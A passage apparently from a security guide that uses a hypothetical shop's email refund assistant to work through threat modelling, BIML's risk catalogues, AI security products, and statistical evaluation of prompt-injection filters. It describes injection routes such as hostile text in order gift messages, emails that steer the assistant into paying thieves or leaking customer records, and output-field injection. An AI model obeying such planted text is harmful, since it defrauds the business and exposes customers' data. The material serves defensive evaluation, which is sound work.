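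The shop should begin by drawing all this, with a box for each part, an arrow for each flow of data, and a line wherever data arrive from someone the shop does not control. Adam Shostack, a specialist in analysing designs for threats, points out in *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that some people who discuss threats and machine learning mean threats to the system, while others mean threats from it. The drawing should help the shop find both threats to the assistant, such as a rival copying its standing instructions, and threats from the assistant to the shop, such as the assistant paying thieves.

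The next step is to list who can write to each input. Anyone in the world can write the email, including its attachments and the sender's name. The customer typed the delivery address and gift message in the order record, and a courier typed the delivery notes, even though the record looks like the shop's own data. The shop's developers write the standing instructions, and the supplier determines the model's parameters. According to the developers' guide *LLM Prompt Injection*, prompt injection is a security risk only where untrusted input meets functionality that can do damage, and developers easily overlook some of those inputs and functions. They could easily overlook the gift message, for example. A thief could order something cheap, put hostile text in that field and then send a polite email, and a filter that checked only the email would find nothing wrong.

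The shop then lists everything the assistant can access and do. David C and NCC Group both advise assuming that an attacker can use every permission the model has. James Wickett, who runs the company DryRun Security, says in Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* that the hardest part for many teams is to stop seeing the model as the brain of the system and treat it as untrusted computing.

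Seen this way, the shop's list is alarming. The lookup tool can open any customer's record, while customers who log in to the website can open only their own. The payment tool accepts any amount and any account. The reply tool can send any text to any address. Together, the lookup and reply tools could let a stranger get another customer's home address by asking for it, even though each tool seems harmless by itself.

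Last, the shop ranks the harms, ideally with rough figures. Suppose two of the day's ten hostile emails succeed and each brings a thief $80. The shop loses $160 a day, or about $58,000 a year. Suppose the assistant also misreads 50 of the 9,990 harmless emails and overpays by $40 each time. These mistakes cost $2,000 a day, more than twelve times as much, and a filter for hostile text would not prevent them. Gray Swan warns that a vendor who tests only for attacks may miss half the ways an agent can fail, but that figure is a guess and would be far too low in this example.

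The honest mistakes will probably stay near 50 a day, but a thief who finds an email that works can send it 1,000 times in a morning and collect $80,000. The thief could also ask for one enormous refund, since the payment tool has no limit. So the shop should estimate both what each harm usually costs and the most it could lose before anyone noticed. The shop could lose the most from large or repeated payments. A leak of customers' records probably comes next, then everyday overpayment, with rude replies and leaked instructions well below.

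### What BIML's lists of risks add

People who diagram their own system tend to leave things out, and a catalogue of known risks can help them notice. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic learned system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model on new inputs) and outputs. It lists what could go wrong with each component and suggests controls for some of the risks. It adds ten risks to the system as a whole and gives the total as 78, although the list has 79 entries because two share a number. Some of the risks don't require an attacker, and in slides for a talk on the list, McGraw gives this as a reason to avoid the name "adversarial machine learning".

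An engineer uses the analysis by matching the nine components to a real system, as McGraw and colleagues did for Google's translation service. The shop's raw data include whatever text the supplier scraped, as well as the emails and order records, because the term covers data a system receives in operation. The supplier assembled the datasets, ran the learning algorithm and evaluated the result. It also runs the model, though the shop may be able to choose a few settings, such as how much randomness goes into each reply. The inputs are the prompts the shop's program puts together, and the outputs are replies, requests for records and refund orders.

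McGraw and colleagues use the label "controlled input stream" for the risk that whoever supplies a system's input can manipulate it. They suggest considering who would have a reason to do so. Often it is the person the system is judging, such as someone applying for a loan. At the shop, it is anyone who wants a refund. As a control, they propose using several sources of input that do not all fail in the same way, since an attacker will find it harder to control every one. They had sensors in mind, but the idea also applies to the shop. A customer can easily claim in an email that a parcel came back, but would have more trouble faking a scan at the warehouse door.

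Their advice on data poisoning has held up less well. They tell engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. If the shop retrained a model each month on its mail, 50 planted claims would make up less than 0.02 per cent of 300,000 emails, so an engineer following this advice might dismiss them. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to poison a model whatever its size, which suggests counting documents instead.

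As described, the shop doesn't train a model on its mail, so customers can't poison the model's parameters that way. The shop can't do anything about poison in the supplier's data. But one of its developers might later paste examples of past refunds into the prompt to make the assistant more consistent. Customers would then be writing part of the prompt used for everyone else's emails, even though the model isn't trained on what they write.

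"API encoding" is one of the system-wide risks. An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another, and McGraw and colleagues warn that "bad things happen" when data and commands mix. Prompt injection fits this description, although nobody had given it that name in 2020. The same mixing can occur in the model's output. Suppose the assistant records each refund as a line in a file, with the order number, the reason and the amount separated by commas. NCC Group points out that an attacker who gets a model to insert an extra comma can disrupt whatever program reads the file next. In the refund file, a number from the reason might end up in the amount column. The shop can prevent this with ordinary code that checks every field, or accepts only an order number from the model and takes the amount from the shop's own records.

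In 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning adapted its analysis to language models and identified 81 risks. It put 23 of them inside the black box, the part of the process that customers cannot see. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) adds that suppliers typically check their own training data only superficially because there is so much of it. McGraw complained to Duo, a security company, that suppliers decide how to manage these risks and don't tell anyone what they did. Choosing an open-source or small model may not help much, since he says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that these carry such risks too. He told Farrow that he wants regulators to make suppliers disclose what went into a model, as food companies list ingredients on a can.

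That leaves 58 risks that a customer may be able to influence. BIML's ranking of them is less useful to the shop. BIML puts recursive pollution first, in which a model's errors spread across the internet and end up in the training data of later models. This may be the greatest risk for the industry, but it would come near the bottom of the shop's own ranking because the shop can do almost nothing about it. BIML would not object to the shop making its own ranking, since it says that even a company whose application merely uses a language model has to study the design of that particular system.

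Shostack reviewed the 2020 analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found the list hard to use. Some entries overlap, and he couldn't tell which problems belonged under the confidentiality of raw data and which under its storage. The list also mixes different kinds of entries, such as text encoding, which an attacker might exploit, and legal trouble, which results from something else going wrong. He also wondered how anyone was meant to use such a long list, and whether senior engineers were supposed to discuss it in a series of meetings. He concluded that it was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though someone could build a tool from it.

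His question about meetings is fair, since 78 risks at ten minutes each would take thirteen hours. The shop could save time by setting aside the 33 entries on dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation, most of which it can only ask its supplier about. Many companies could start with something shorter. Shostack contrasts BIML's list with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that engineers can apply to a drawing in one session. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* describes another short method. When someone at the university requests a review, the security team typically starts by discussing a set of questions drawn from OWASP's ten weaknesses with the lead developers.

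Shostack notes that people could test how usable BIML's list is, and he suspects it would suit specialists in machine learning security better than ordinary engineers or security staff. If so, the shop would do best to make its own drawing first, then use the list to find anything the drawing omits.

### Which systems have little to fear

Schulhoff thinks most companies could skip much of this work, because hostile prompts won't be a concern for them "in 99% of cases". In his view, the risk depends on what a system can do. A user may trick a chatbot without tools into writing hate speech or dangerous instructions, but could also get these directly from the underlying model, and only its developer can prevent that. A retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and answers from them, is safe if the company has set its permissions properly. An agent that writes and runs code is safe in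 a sandbox (an isolated environment) if it has no access to external data. A system such as an email assistant that can both read and send mail is dangerous, because a stranger's message may get it to forward the user's mail to an attacker.

The refund assistant clearly belongs with the email assistant. It reads strangers' mail and can pay them.

This triage works well when the only person who can write to the model is also the only person its output affects. If someone coaxes a rude poem out of a recipe chatbot and reads it alone, a filter would have prevented very little harm. The same reasoning follows from *LLM Prompt Injection*, since a system with no functionality that can do damage lacks one of the two conditions for a security risk. A company with ten such chatbots and one refund assistant should put nearly all its security effort into the assistant.

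But a chatbot without tools may still read text from people other than its user. NCC Group gives the example of a model that summarises forum comments, where someone can post a comment that changes the summary other people get. If the shop's chatbot summarised product reviews, a rival could post a review to try to make it warn customers off a product, which could cost the shop money.

A chatbot can also commit its owner to something, such as a refund. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) lists legal liability among the harms that a malicious query can cause the owner. A user can't get a promise of a refund in a shop's name from another company's chatbot. This is an exception to Schulhoff's argument that a chatbot can't do any damage that a user couldn't do elsewhere, which is true of hate speech.

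The software around the model also matters. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* points out that a chatbot is still a web application acting on user input. If the shop's website displays the model's replies without checking them for code, an attacker may be able to run a script in the browser of an employee who reads the conversation later. This is a lapse in ordinary security, as Schulhoff might well say, but a manager who has read that chatbots are safe may not look for it.

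EchoLeak was a counterexample to Schulhoff's advice on retrieval systems, because permissions usually control who can read a document, not who can write one. The advice should hold for a handbook that only the shop's managers can edit, but not for a collection that includes customers' emails. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also warns that neither retrieval nor fine-tuning fully protects a system against injection.

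Such a classification can also go out of date quickly. The shop might launch a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, connect it to the order database in the spring and let it issue refunds by the autumn. Each change may look small to the team making it, so the shop should repeat the triage whenever it adds a tool or a source of text. Schulhoff's advice to stop worrying is sound if only the user can write to anything the model reads and only the user bears the consequences of its output.

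### What each kind of product can do

Schulhoff says the AI security industry mostly sells filters and automated red teaming, which is software that generates attacks to find failures. He describes how a vendor might sell both, though he admits this is somewhat speculative. The vendor runs its attack software against the customer's model, shows an alarmed executive the failures and offers a filter to catch them. He objects that attack software finds failures in every language model, so the executive has learned very little about the company's own risk.

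Model scanners, monitoring tools and human testers make up most of the rest of the market. The table shows what each kind of product could do if it worked as intended.

| Product | What it could reduce | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hostile text in the inputs it checks; confidential data in the outputs it checks | Excessive permissions, most honest mistakes, and text that arrives by a route it does not check |
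| Automated red teaming | Failures that the owner can fix after learning of them | Anything at all until someone acts on the results |
| Model scanner | Hidden code, and perhaps some tampering, in model files the company downloads | Prompt injection, and any fault in a hosted model |
| Inventory and monitoring tools | Assistants that nobody approved; the time an attack continues before someone notices | The losses before the alert |
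| Human testing service | Flaws in the design and permissions of one particular system | Flaws that a later change introduces |

Palit and Woods searched for filters in August 2024, found 13, and compared the features that vendors claimed in their websites, documentation and brochures. Vendors claimed that all 13 products protected against prompt injection and 12 against leaks of personal data, but only about a third against denial of service. They also claimed that ten checked outputs as well as inputs. Output checks matter to the shop because its most dangerous output is an order to the payment tool, which no customer or employee reads before the tool sends the money. A product that only scans replies for offensive language may count as checking outputs, so the shop has to ask vendors whether their products also check refund orders.

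A customer that only calls a hosted model gains little from a model scanner or a tool against training-data poisoning, because it has access to neither the model file nor the training data. Gray Swan lists selling such tools to these customers as one of its seven warning signs about a vendor. But it goes too far in claiming that choosing a hosted model ends these threats. Poison in the supplier's data could still make the refund assistant misbehave. The shop cannot find or remove that poison, so it can only limit what the assistant is able to do.

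A few lines later, Gray Swan calls data poisoning a critical issue for the same customers. This is consistent with the earlier statement only if it refers to documents the model reads while running, such as the shop's product reviews. A buyer who hears "data poisoning" from a vendor should ask which data the vendor means. If the shop instead downloaded an open model and trained it further on its own computers, a scanner would have a file to inspect and the shop would have training data to protect.

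Schulhoff sees little value in filters but considers monitoring, compliance and governance very useful. If the thief sent the same successful email 1,000 times, an alert that stopped payments after twenty similar refunds would cut the shop's loss from $80,000 to $1,600. The alert would have to be based on payments, because a tool that records only prompts and replies might miss the pattern if the thief kept changing the wording. An inventory of AI systems might be the most useful purchase for a large company whose departments have each built several, but it wouldn't help a shop with one assistant.

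Human testers can look for flaws that attack software may not, such as the gift message or the combination of the lookup and reply tools. Schulhoff recommends they focus on the layer between the model and the surrounding software, where he thinks things go wrong. He sees no point in most companies testing the model alone. He sells such tests, but his advice fits the shop's ranking, in which the worst harms all depend on what its tools allow.

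These products usually wouldn't cap refunds. The shop's programmers can do that in the payment tool, which would limit the largest single loss whichever product the shop bought.

### Turning a slogan into a claim that someone can test

Suppose a vendor now offers the shop a filter that "blocks 99% of prompt injections". Nobody can test that as it stands. A percentage needs a definite set of things to be a percentage of, and as Schulhoff observes, there are vastly more possible prompts than atoms in the universe. The shop could propose this instead:

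> Version 4.2 of the filter runs in front of the shop's refund assistant with the settings the shop will use. An independent tester writes 300 attacks for this assistant in English, Spanish and Polish, and may revise each one up to 50 times. The filter stops at least 297 of the 300 attacks and flags no more than 50 of 10,000 harmless emails from the shop's own customers.

The source of the attacks can determine how well a product scores in a test. When Palit and Woods ran attacks from several sources against the same commercial filter, it missed none from one generator and 83 per cent from another. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Gray Swan says that a vendor who uses a model to generate attacks on that same model will produce attacks with the model's own blind spots. That is one reason to bring in an outside tester, and the vendor's interest in a good score is another.

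The claim should say which languages it covers, because people in the industry told Schulhoff that vendors rely heavily on English tests, and translation is a well-known way to attack a filter. The shop should name the languages its customers write in, and perhaps one or two that they don't, since a thief can write in any language the model understands.

Even if a filter does catch 99 per cent of hostile emails, a thief can keep trying, and one who learns from each failure will probably get through sooner. In the restated claim, an attack therefore counts as stopped only if the filter catches every version of it.

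Without a limit on false alarms, a vendor could meet the claim with a filter that flagged every email. McGraw and colleagues list too many alarms as a system-wide risk, which they call "cry wolf", because people start to ignore a system that constantly raises them. Even at the limit of 50 in 10,000, the filter would delay about 50 honest customers a day, which the shop may decide is too many.

Palit and Woods found one vendor that updated its filter daily and others that updated weekly, so version 4.2 may be replaced before the tester finishes the report. The shop can ask the vendor to repeat an agreed test after each major change and to report the result even when it gets worse.

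Palit and Woods tested filters with and without the application's standing instructions in front of each prompt. Most filters' results changed, some for the better and some for the worse, so a result from a bare chatbot may not carry over to the refund assistant. The shop should also have the tester try every route in its drawing, including the gift message.

The word "stops" also needs a definition. A hostile email might get past the filter and still do no harm because the model doesn't act on it. The vendor could count this as a success for the whole system, while under the restated claim it is a failure of the filter. Both figures are useful, but the shop needs to know which one it has been given, because when the supplier replaces the model, the new one may act on emails that the old one ignored.

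A vendor's refusal to promise 297 out of 300 could be a sign of honesty, but the vendor should still be able to describe the test behind its 99 per cent in the same terms. If the test used single attempts in English against a general chatbot, the figure may be accurate, but it gives the shop little idea of how the filter will handle a thief who writes in Polish and keeps trying.

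## Measuring how well a filter detects attacks

The restated claim sets separate limits for attacks and harmless emails because a filter can fail either by missing an attack or by flagging an honest customer's email. Many published scores combine both failures in a single figure, which can make a useless filter look excellent if the test uses the wrong mix of messages.

### Four counts and four rates

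To score a filter, a tester runs it on messages that someone has already labelled hostile or harmless, and counts four results. True positives (TP) are hostile messages that the filter flags, and false negatives (FN) are hostile messages that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless messages that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless messages that it lets through. The usual rates follow from these counts:

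$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of hostile messages that the filter flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hostile, which someone reviewing those messages would want to know. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter judges correctly.

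The detection rate depends only on the hostile messages and the false alarm rate only on the harmless ones, so the tester can include any number of each without changing either rate. Precision and accuracy do change with the proportion of hostile messages. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate on the shop's 10,000 daily emails, because only ten of them are hostile.

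### A test of seven filters

Palit and Woods found 13 filters, nine proprietary and four open source, but could test only seven. These were all four open-source tools and three proprietary ones: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Only four of the proprietary vendors offered a free trial, and others did not respond to requests for access. Vendors that let outsiders test their products may well have better products, so the results could make the market as a whole look better than it is.

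The main test had 500 prompts, of which 379 (75.8 per cent) were hostile and 121 harmless. Palit and Woods wrote some of the attacks by hand and produced the rest with three attack generators. They designed the test around four applications: a translator, a personal finance chatbot, a tool that turns questions into database commands, and a general chatbot. They ran the filters with and without the application's standing instructions as context. They also tested the filters on a public collection from the company deepset, with 263 hostile prompts and 399 harmless ones. For comparison, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, an ordinary language model, to classify the same prompts.

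Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, in per cent. LangKit has two rows because Palit and Woods tested two of its scanners.

| Tool | Without context | With context | Public collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1 / 5.7 | 70.9 / 14.0 | 70.7 / 0.7 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4 / 6.6 | 48.0 / 7.4 | 38.9 / 0 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0 / 8.2 | 31.9 / 9.9 | 44.4 / 7.2 |
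| LLM Guard | 60.4 / 12.3 | 56.2 / 36.3 | 41.4 / 1.0 |
| Vigil | 51.6 / 9.0 | 41.6 / 4.1 | 45.2 / 1.2 |
| Rebuff | 84.0 / 68.0 | timed out | 75.6 / 28.8 |
| LangKit, similarity | 21.8 / 9.9 | 45.3 / 14.8 | 53.6 / 18.7 |
| LangKit, canary | 13.0 / 0 | 13.9 / 0 | 2.2 / 0.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9 / 43.8 | 98.9 / 85.9 | 95.0 / 43.1 |

With context, Lakera Guard was the most accurate dedicated filter, at 74.6 per cent. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8 per cent, because that share of the prompts was hostile. ChatGPT scored 78.4 per cent by flagging nearly every prompt. Palit and Woods noticed the problem and consider ChatGPT's false alarm rate far too high for use as a filter.

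Their breakdown by source of attack is less reliable than these totals. In it, ChatGPT with context missed every attack they had written by hand, but its overall detection rate of 98.9 per cent allows only about four misses among all 379 attacks. Lakera Guard's very different results against different attack generators come from the same breakdown, so they need some caution too.

### What the same rates would mean at the shop

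Suppose the shop put Lakera Guard in front of its refund assistant and the filter performed exactly as it did with context, with a detection rate of 0.709 and a false alarm rate of 0.14. Each day it would catch about seven of the ten hostile emails:

$$10 \times 0.709 \approx 7$$

It would also flag about 1,400 honest customers:

$$9{,}990 \times 0.14 \approx 1{,}400$$

Precision in the test was 0.94, so nearly every flagged prompt was an attack. At the shop, only 7 of roughly 1,407 flagged emails would be attacks, or about 0.5 per cent. Precision falls because attacks are much rarer at the shop, not because the filter is worse. The shop gets 999 harmless emails for every hostile one, whereas the test had about three hostile prompts for every harmless one.

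The general formula, for a detection rate $d$, a false alarm rate $f$ and a base rate $\pi$ (the share of all messages that are hostile), is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When attacks are rare, $f$ matters much more than $d$. At Lakera Guard's rates on the public collection ($d = 0.707$ and $f = 0.007$), the shop would still catch about seven attacks a day, but with about 70 false alarms instead of 1,400, so precision would be about 9 per cent. Perfect detection with $f$ still at 0.14 would raise precision only from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent.

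The 1,400 figure may be much too high for ordinary customer email. Palit and Woods used attack techniques in 30 of their 121 harmless prompts. The filter flagged about 17 harmless prompts in all, and if most of those were among the 30, it might flag very few emails from real customers. The shop's base rate is also invented, and a real company seldom knows its own. If one email in 100 were hostile instead of one in 1,000, precision at the public-collection rates would be about 50 per cent.

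The test was also small. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much a measured share could be off by chance. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 17 false alarms among 121 prompts, the interval is 9 to 21 per cent, or about 900 to 2,100 false alarms a day at the shop. The 0.7 per cent on the public collection comes from three false alarms among 399 prompts, and its interval of 0.3 to 2.2 per cent corresponds to roughly 26 to 220 a day. Both ranges assume that the harmless prompts resemble the shop's mail, although they were not meant to.

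### Later independent tests

Vendors have replaced or updated much of what Palit and Woods tested in 2024. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn tested five products, including Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025). LLM Guard flagged about 80 per cent of jailbreak prompts but only 0.2 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests. (The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's main table seem to be swapped, judging by its breakdown by kind of harm.) The 0.2 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because a tool that detects injections isn't really meant to flag a plain question about bombs.

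A much larger follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a filter vendor. They tested prompt injection on two public collections, one of them deepset's. Lakera Guard detected 95.6 per cent of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 14.4 per cent, and an open tool called PIGuard detected 92.1 per cent with a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. General language models detected at most 69.2 per cent, but the researchers had asked them to look for harm rather than injections.

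At the shop, Lakera Guard would produce more than 1,400 false alarms a day and PIGuard about 30, although most buyers would find it hard to choose between 95.6 and 92.1 per cent. About 23 per cent of the emails PIGuard flagged would be attacks, a precision that is by far the best result here. A clerk could easily read the 39 emails it would flag each day.

This result may not hold for real mail. Both collections had been public for more than a year, so a developer could have trained a filter on them, and the test included no real traffic. PIGuard also did far worse when Waibl and colleagues gave it harmless requests surrounded by jailbreak language. It flagged 58.5 per cent of them, and Lakera Guard flagged 81.9 per cent. The researchers counted these as false alarms because the requests themselves were harmless. But a shop might want to block an email that tells its assistant to play a lawless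 robot before asking about delivery times, and would then count flagging it as a success.

### Do filters do well because they have seen the test?

Training a filter on the prompts used to test it is the simplest way to get a high score. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers gather attack prompts from the same public collections that testers use.

Palit and Woods write that every tool did better on the deepset collection, and they suspect that either its attacks are simpler or vendors had trained on it. Their figures only partly support the claim that every tool did better. Accuracy mostly rose, but 60 per cent of the collection is harmless, which raises the accuracy of any filter that flags little. Compared with the test without context, detection rose for four of the eight scanners and fell for the other four.

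Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a larger gap. He tested ten openly available guardrail models (filters built from language models) on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but concedes that his data can't prove it.

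The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 38 per cent of the public prompts were harmless, against 7 per cent of the new ones. A model that rarely flagged anything would score worse on the new set even if it detected attacks just as well. Young's totals give rough detection rates for hostile prompts alone. Qwen3Guard detected about 90 per cent of the public attacks and between 29 and 36 per cent of the new ones, so it did get worse at detection. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1 to 24.8 per cent in accuracy, but it detected only 21 or 22 per cent of the public attacks and 19 to 27 per cent of the new ones. Nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. Young's conclusion that every model got much worse on unseen attacks is therefore too strong.

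Qwen3Guard's fall may have happened because the new prompts differed from the public ones in kind as well as in date. Many of the public prompts ask bluntly for something harmful, while most of Young's present the request as research, a security audit or a sympathetic personal story. He says that his choice may favour styles of attack he expected to succeed. Some of his examples are hardly attacks. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Another comes from a customer who missed the return deadline because of a death in the family and asks for a refund. Young classes this as subtle social engineering, but shops get such requests routinely, and a filter that blocked them would be a nuisance.

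A fairer test of contamination would compare old blunt requests with newly written ones, so that the prompts differed only in age. If Qwen3Guard caught the old requests but missed the new ones, contamination would be the likely explanation. Young wrote ten direct requests and ten overt attempts to override instructions, but twenty prompts are too few to show whether contamination occurred.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence on a related problem. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and his paper promotes a type of detector, so his comparisons with rival products call for some caution. His main result, however, reflects badly on his own classifiers. He trained them on 18 collections of prompts and tested them in two ways. The first test used unseen prompts from the same collections as the training data. For the second, he left one whole collection out of training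 and tested on that.

Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hostile prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In a typical case, AUC was 0.996 on prompts from collections used in training and 0.912 on prompts from other collections. Across four underlying language models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Such a gap can arise even if no test prompt appears in the training data. A second classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6 per cent of the time, so a detector could score well partly by learning that prompts formatted like one collection are usually attacks.

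One of the collections consists of business emails from the energy company Enron. When the training data included other Enron emails, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of those in the test. When the training data included no Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 17.4 per cent. The two samples differed in size, so the comparison is approximate. At the shop, the same increase would raise false alarms from about 80 a day to more than 1,700. The shop's mail will be unfamiliar to any filter it buys, so the second figure is the better guide.

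A test set can also favour one filter by accident. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model scored about 97 per cent, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because they had generated part of the test with another Mistral model. After they had a different model rewrite those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent, while no other system's score changed much.

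Contamination in the strict sense therefore remains unproven for Qwen3Guard, but the shop doesn't need to settle the question. A filter's public score overstates how well it would detect attacks in unfamiliar mail whether it memorised the test, learned patterns specific to the test's sources, or had encountered only blunt attacks.

### A trial on the shop's own mail

The false alarm rate is the easier of the two to measure. The shop can have the filter record its verdicts for a week or two without blocking anything, and have clerks read every email it flags. They don't need to read the rest, because almost all of those emails are harmless, and so the number of wrongly flagged emails divided by the total number of emails is close enough to the false alarm rate. The sample should include the shop's unusual cases, such as long threads, angry complaints and emails from the weeks after Christmas.

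Results on other people's documents are a poor substitute for a trial on the buyer's own. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test of eleven filters on legal contracts, which are full of instructions. Some filters flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing. None was clearly better than a simple list of suspicious phrases, and the paper concludes that none was usable for the purpose. A buyer could include its own phrase list in the trial, since a paid product should at least beat it.

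Customers also write harmless things that look like attacks, such as "Please ignore my previous email". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), in which the makers of a filter compare it with its rivals, uses harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77 per cent of the prompts with one such word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. The makers' own filter flagged none, but each group had only about 113 prompts, so the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3 per cent. The test is still worth copying, and the shop can do so by searching its old mail for such phrases and reporting the results on those emails separately.

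A test should give the filter each email in the same form it will have in service. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a study of injections in web pages, found that detection fell by about 14 to 16 points when the detectors received the page as Markdown, a plain-text format, even though the whole attack was still there. An email may arrive as a formatted page, and the shop's program may strip it to plain text before the model reads it. Testing the filter on the wrong version could overstate or understate how well it detects attacks.

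The shop can't get a detection rate from live mail. If ten of 10,000 emails are hostile, it would have to read them all to find the ones the filter missed, and it would still have only ten attacks to count. To measure the rate, it needs the independent tester's attacks, which nobody should publish before the test. Before anyone runs the filter, the shop should write down what counts as an attack, and two people should label each message separately. They will probably disagree about the bereaved customer, and it is better to discuss that before the results come in.

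The 300 attacks in the restated claim could be 100 in each of English, Spanish and Polish, with a result for each language. A filter may be weakest in a language the buyer wouldn't expect. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the filter of the same name detected 99.9 per cent of injections in Russian but only 88 per cent in English. The filter's makers wrote the paper and have an obvious interest in the result. The sets of injections contained no harmless prompts, so, as the paper notes, readers should check these figures against the false alarms.

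It also offers a useful precaution. The makers had four internal test sets, and the first three influenced their decisions during development. They set the fourth aside before they began and used it only once, on the finished model. The shop can similarly give the vendor one batch of emails for setting up the filter and keep a second batch for the trial. The attacks are good for only one trial. If the filter runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will have a copy of every attack after the trial, so testing the next version will require new ones.

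Most filters compute a score for each message and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more messages from customers. A vendor that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its product look best, so the shop should fix the threshold in advance, using the first batch of emails. The choice of setting can make a large difference. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle category for controversial requests. When Waibl and colleagues counted that category as harmful, the filter detected 94.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 82.3 per cent when they did not.

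Setting the false alarm rate first can reveal that a filter is weak even if it scores reasonably well on other measures. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses this method to compare LLM Guard with the paper's own detectors on a set of prompts in which the harmless ones closely resemble attacks. At the threshold where LLM Guard flagged 5 per cent of the harmless prompts, it caught 0.3 per cent of the attacks, whereas flagging 5 per cent of all the prompts at random would have caught about 5 per cent of them.

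Next, the shop has to decide how much uncertainty from chance it will accept. If the filter stops 297 of the 300 attacks, the interval around 99 per cent runs from about 97.1 to 99.7 per cent. For 99 out of 100 attacks in a single language, the interval is wider, from 94.6 to 99.8 per cent. A filter that really stops 99 per cent of such attacks would still miss more than three of the 300, and so fail the trial, about a third of the time. If that seems unfair to the vendor, the two sides can agree on a larger trial or a lower pass mark, but they should do so beforehand.

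These intervals assume that the attacks are independent. If the tester has six ideas and writes fifty versions of each, the filter will tend to catch or miss all fifty versions of an idea together, so the trial will be closer to one with six attacks than one with 300. Waibl and colleagues widened their detection intervals to allow for this, because many of their jailbreaks were variations on the same request.

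The test needs an even larger number of harmless emails. If a filter raises 50 false alarms on 10,000 of them, its false alarm rate is between about 0.4 and 0.7 per cent, which is precise enough for planning. A vendor who reports no false alarms on 300 harmless emails has shown only that the rate is probably below 1.3 per cent, or about 130 false alarms a day at the shop. For half of the flagged emails to be real attacks, the shop could have only about seven false alarms a day. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, it would need to test the filter on about 5,500 harmless emails and get no false alarms.

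The trial should also record the delay for every message. In the tests by Palit and Woods, Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt without context and 0.3 seconds with it. Rebuff took 29 seconds without context and several minutes with it. Customers who wait days for a refund won't notice 29 seconds, but 10,000 emails a day would need more than 80 hours of processing at that speed, so the shop would have to run at least four copies of Rebuff at once. Averages can hide slow cases, so the shop should check the delay on its longest threads separately. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds on most of the collections in *BELLS-O* but 1.1 seconds on one with very long prompts.

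Some filters occasionally give no verdict. Young found that two of his ten guardrail models answered the prompt instead of classifying it, one in 13.6 per cent of cases and the other in 11.1. Waibl and colleagues left responses without a verdict out of their rates, which is reasonable in a comparison of classifiers. At the shop, though, the software still has to handle the email. If it lets unclassified emails through, the trial should count an unclassified attack as a miss, and if it holds them back, the trial should count an unclassified customer email as a false alarm.

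The shop also needs the vendor's permission. Young left commercial services out of his study because their terms restrict this kind of testing. A shop about to spend money has more leverage than a university researcher, and it can ask for the right to run and repeat the trial before it signs. An update can make a filter worse. In the test on contracts, version 2 of a filter from ProtectAI had more than ten times the false alarm rate of version 1.

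## Testing a filter against attackers who adapt

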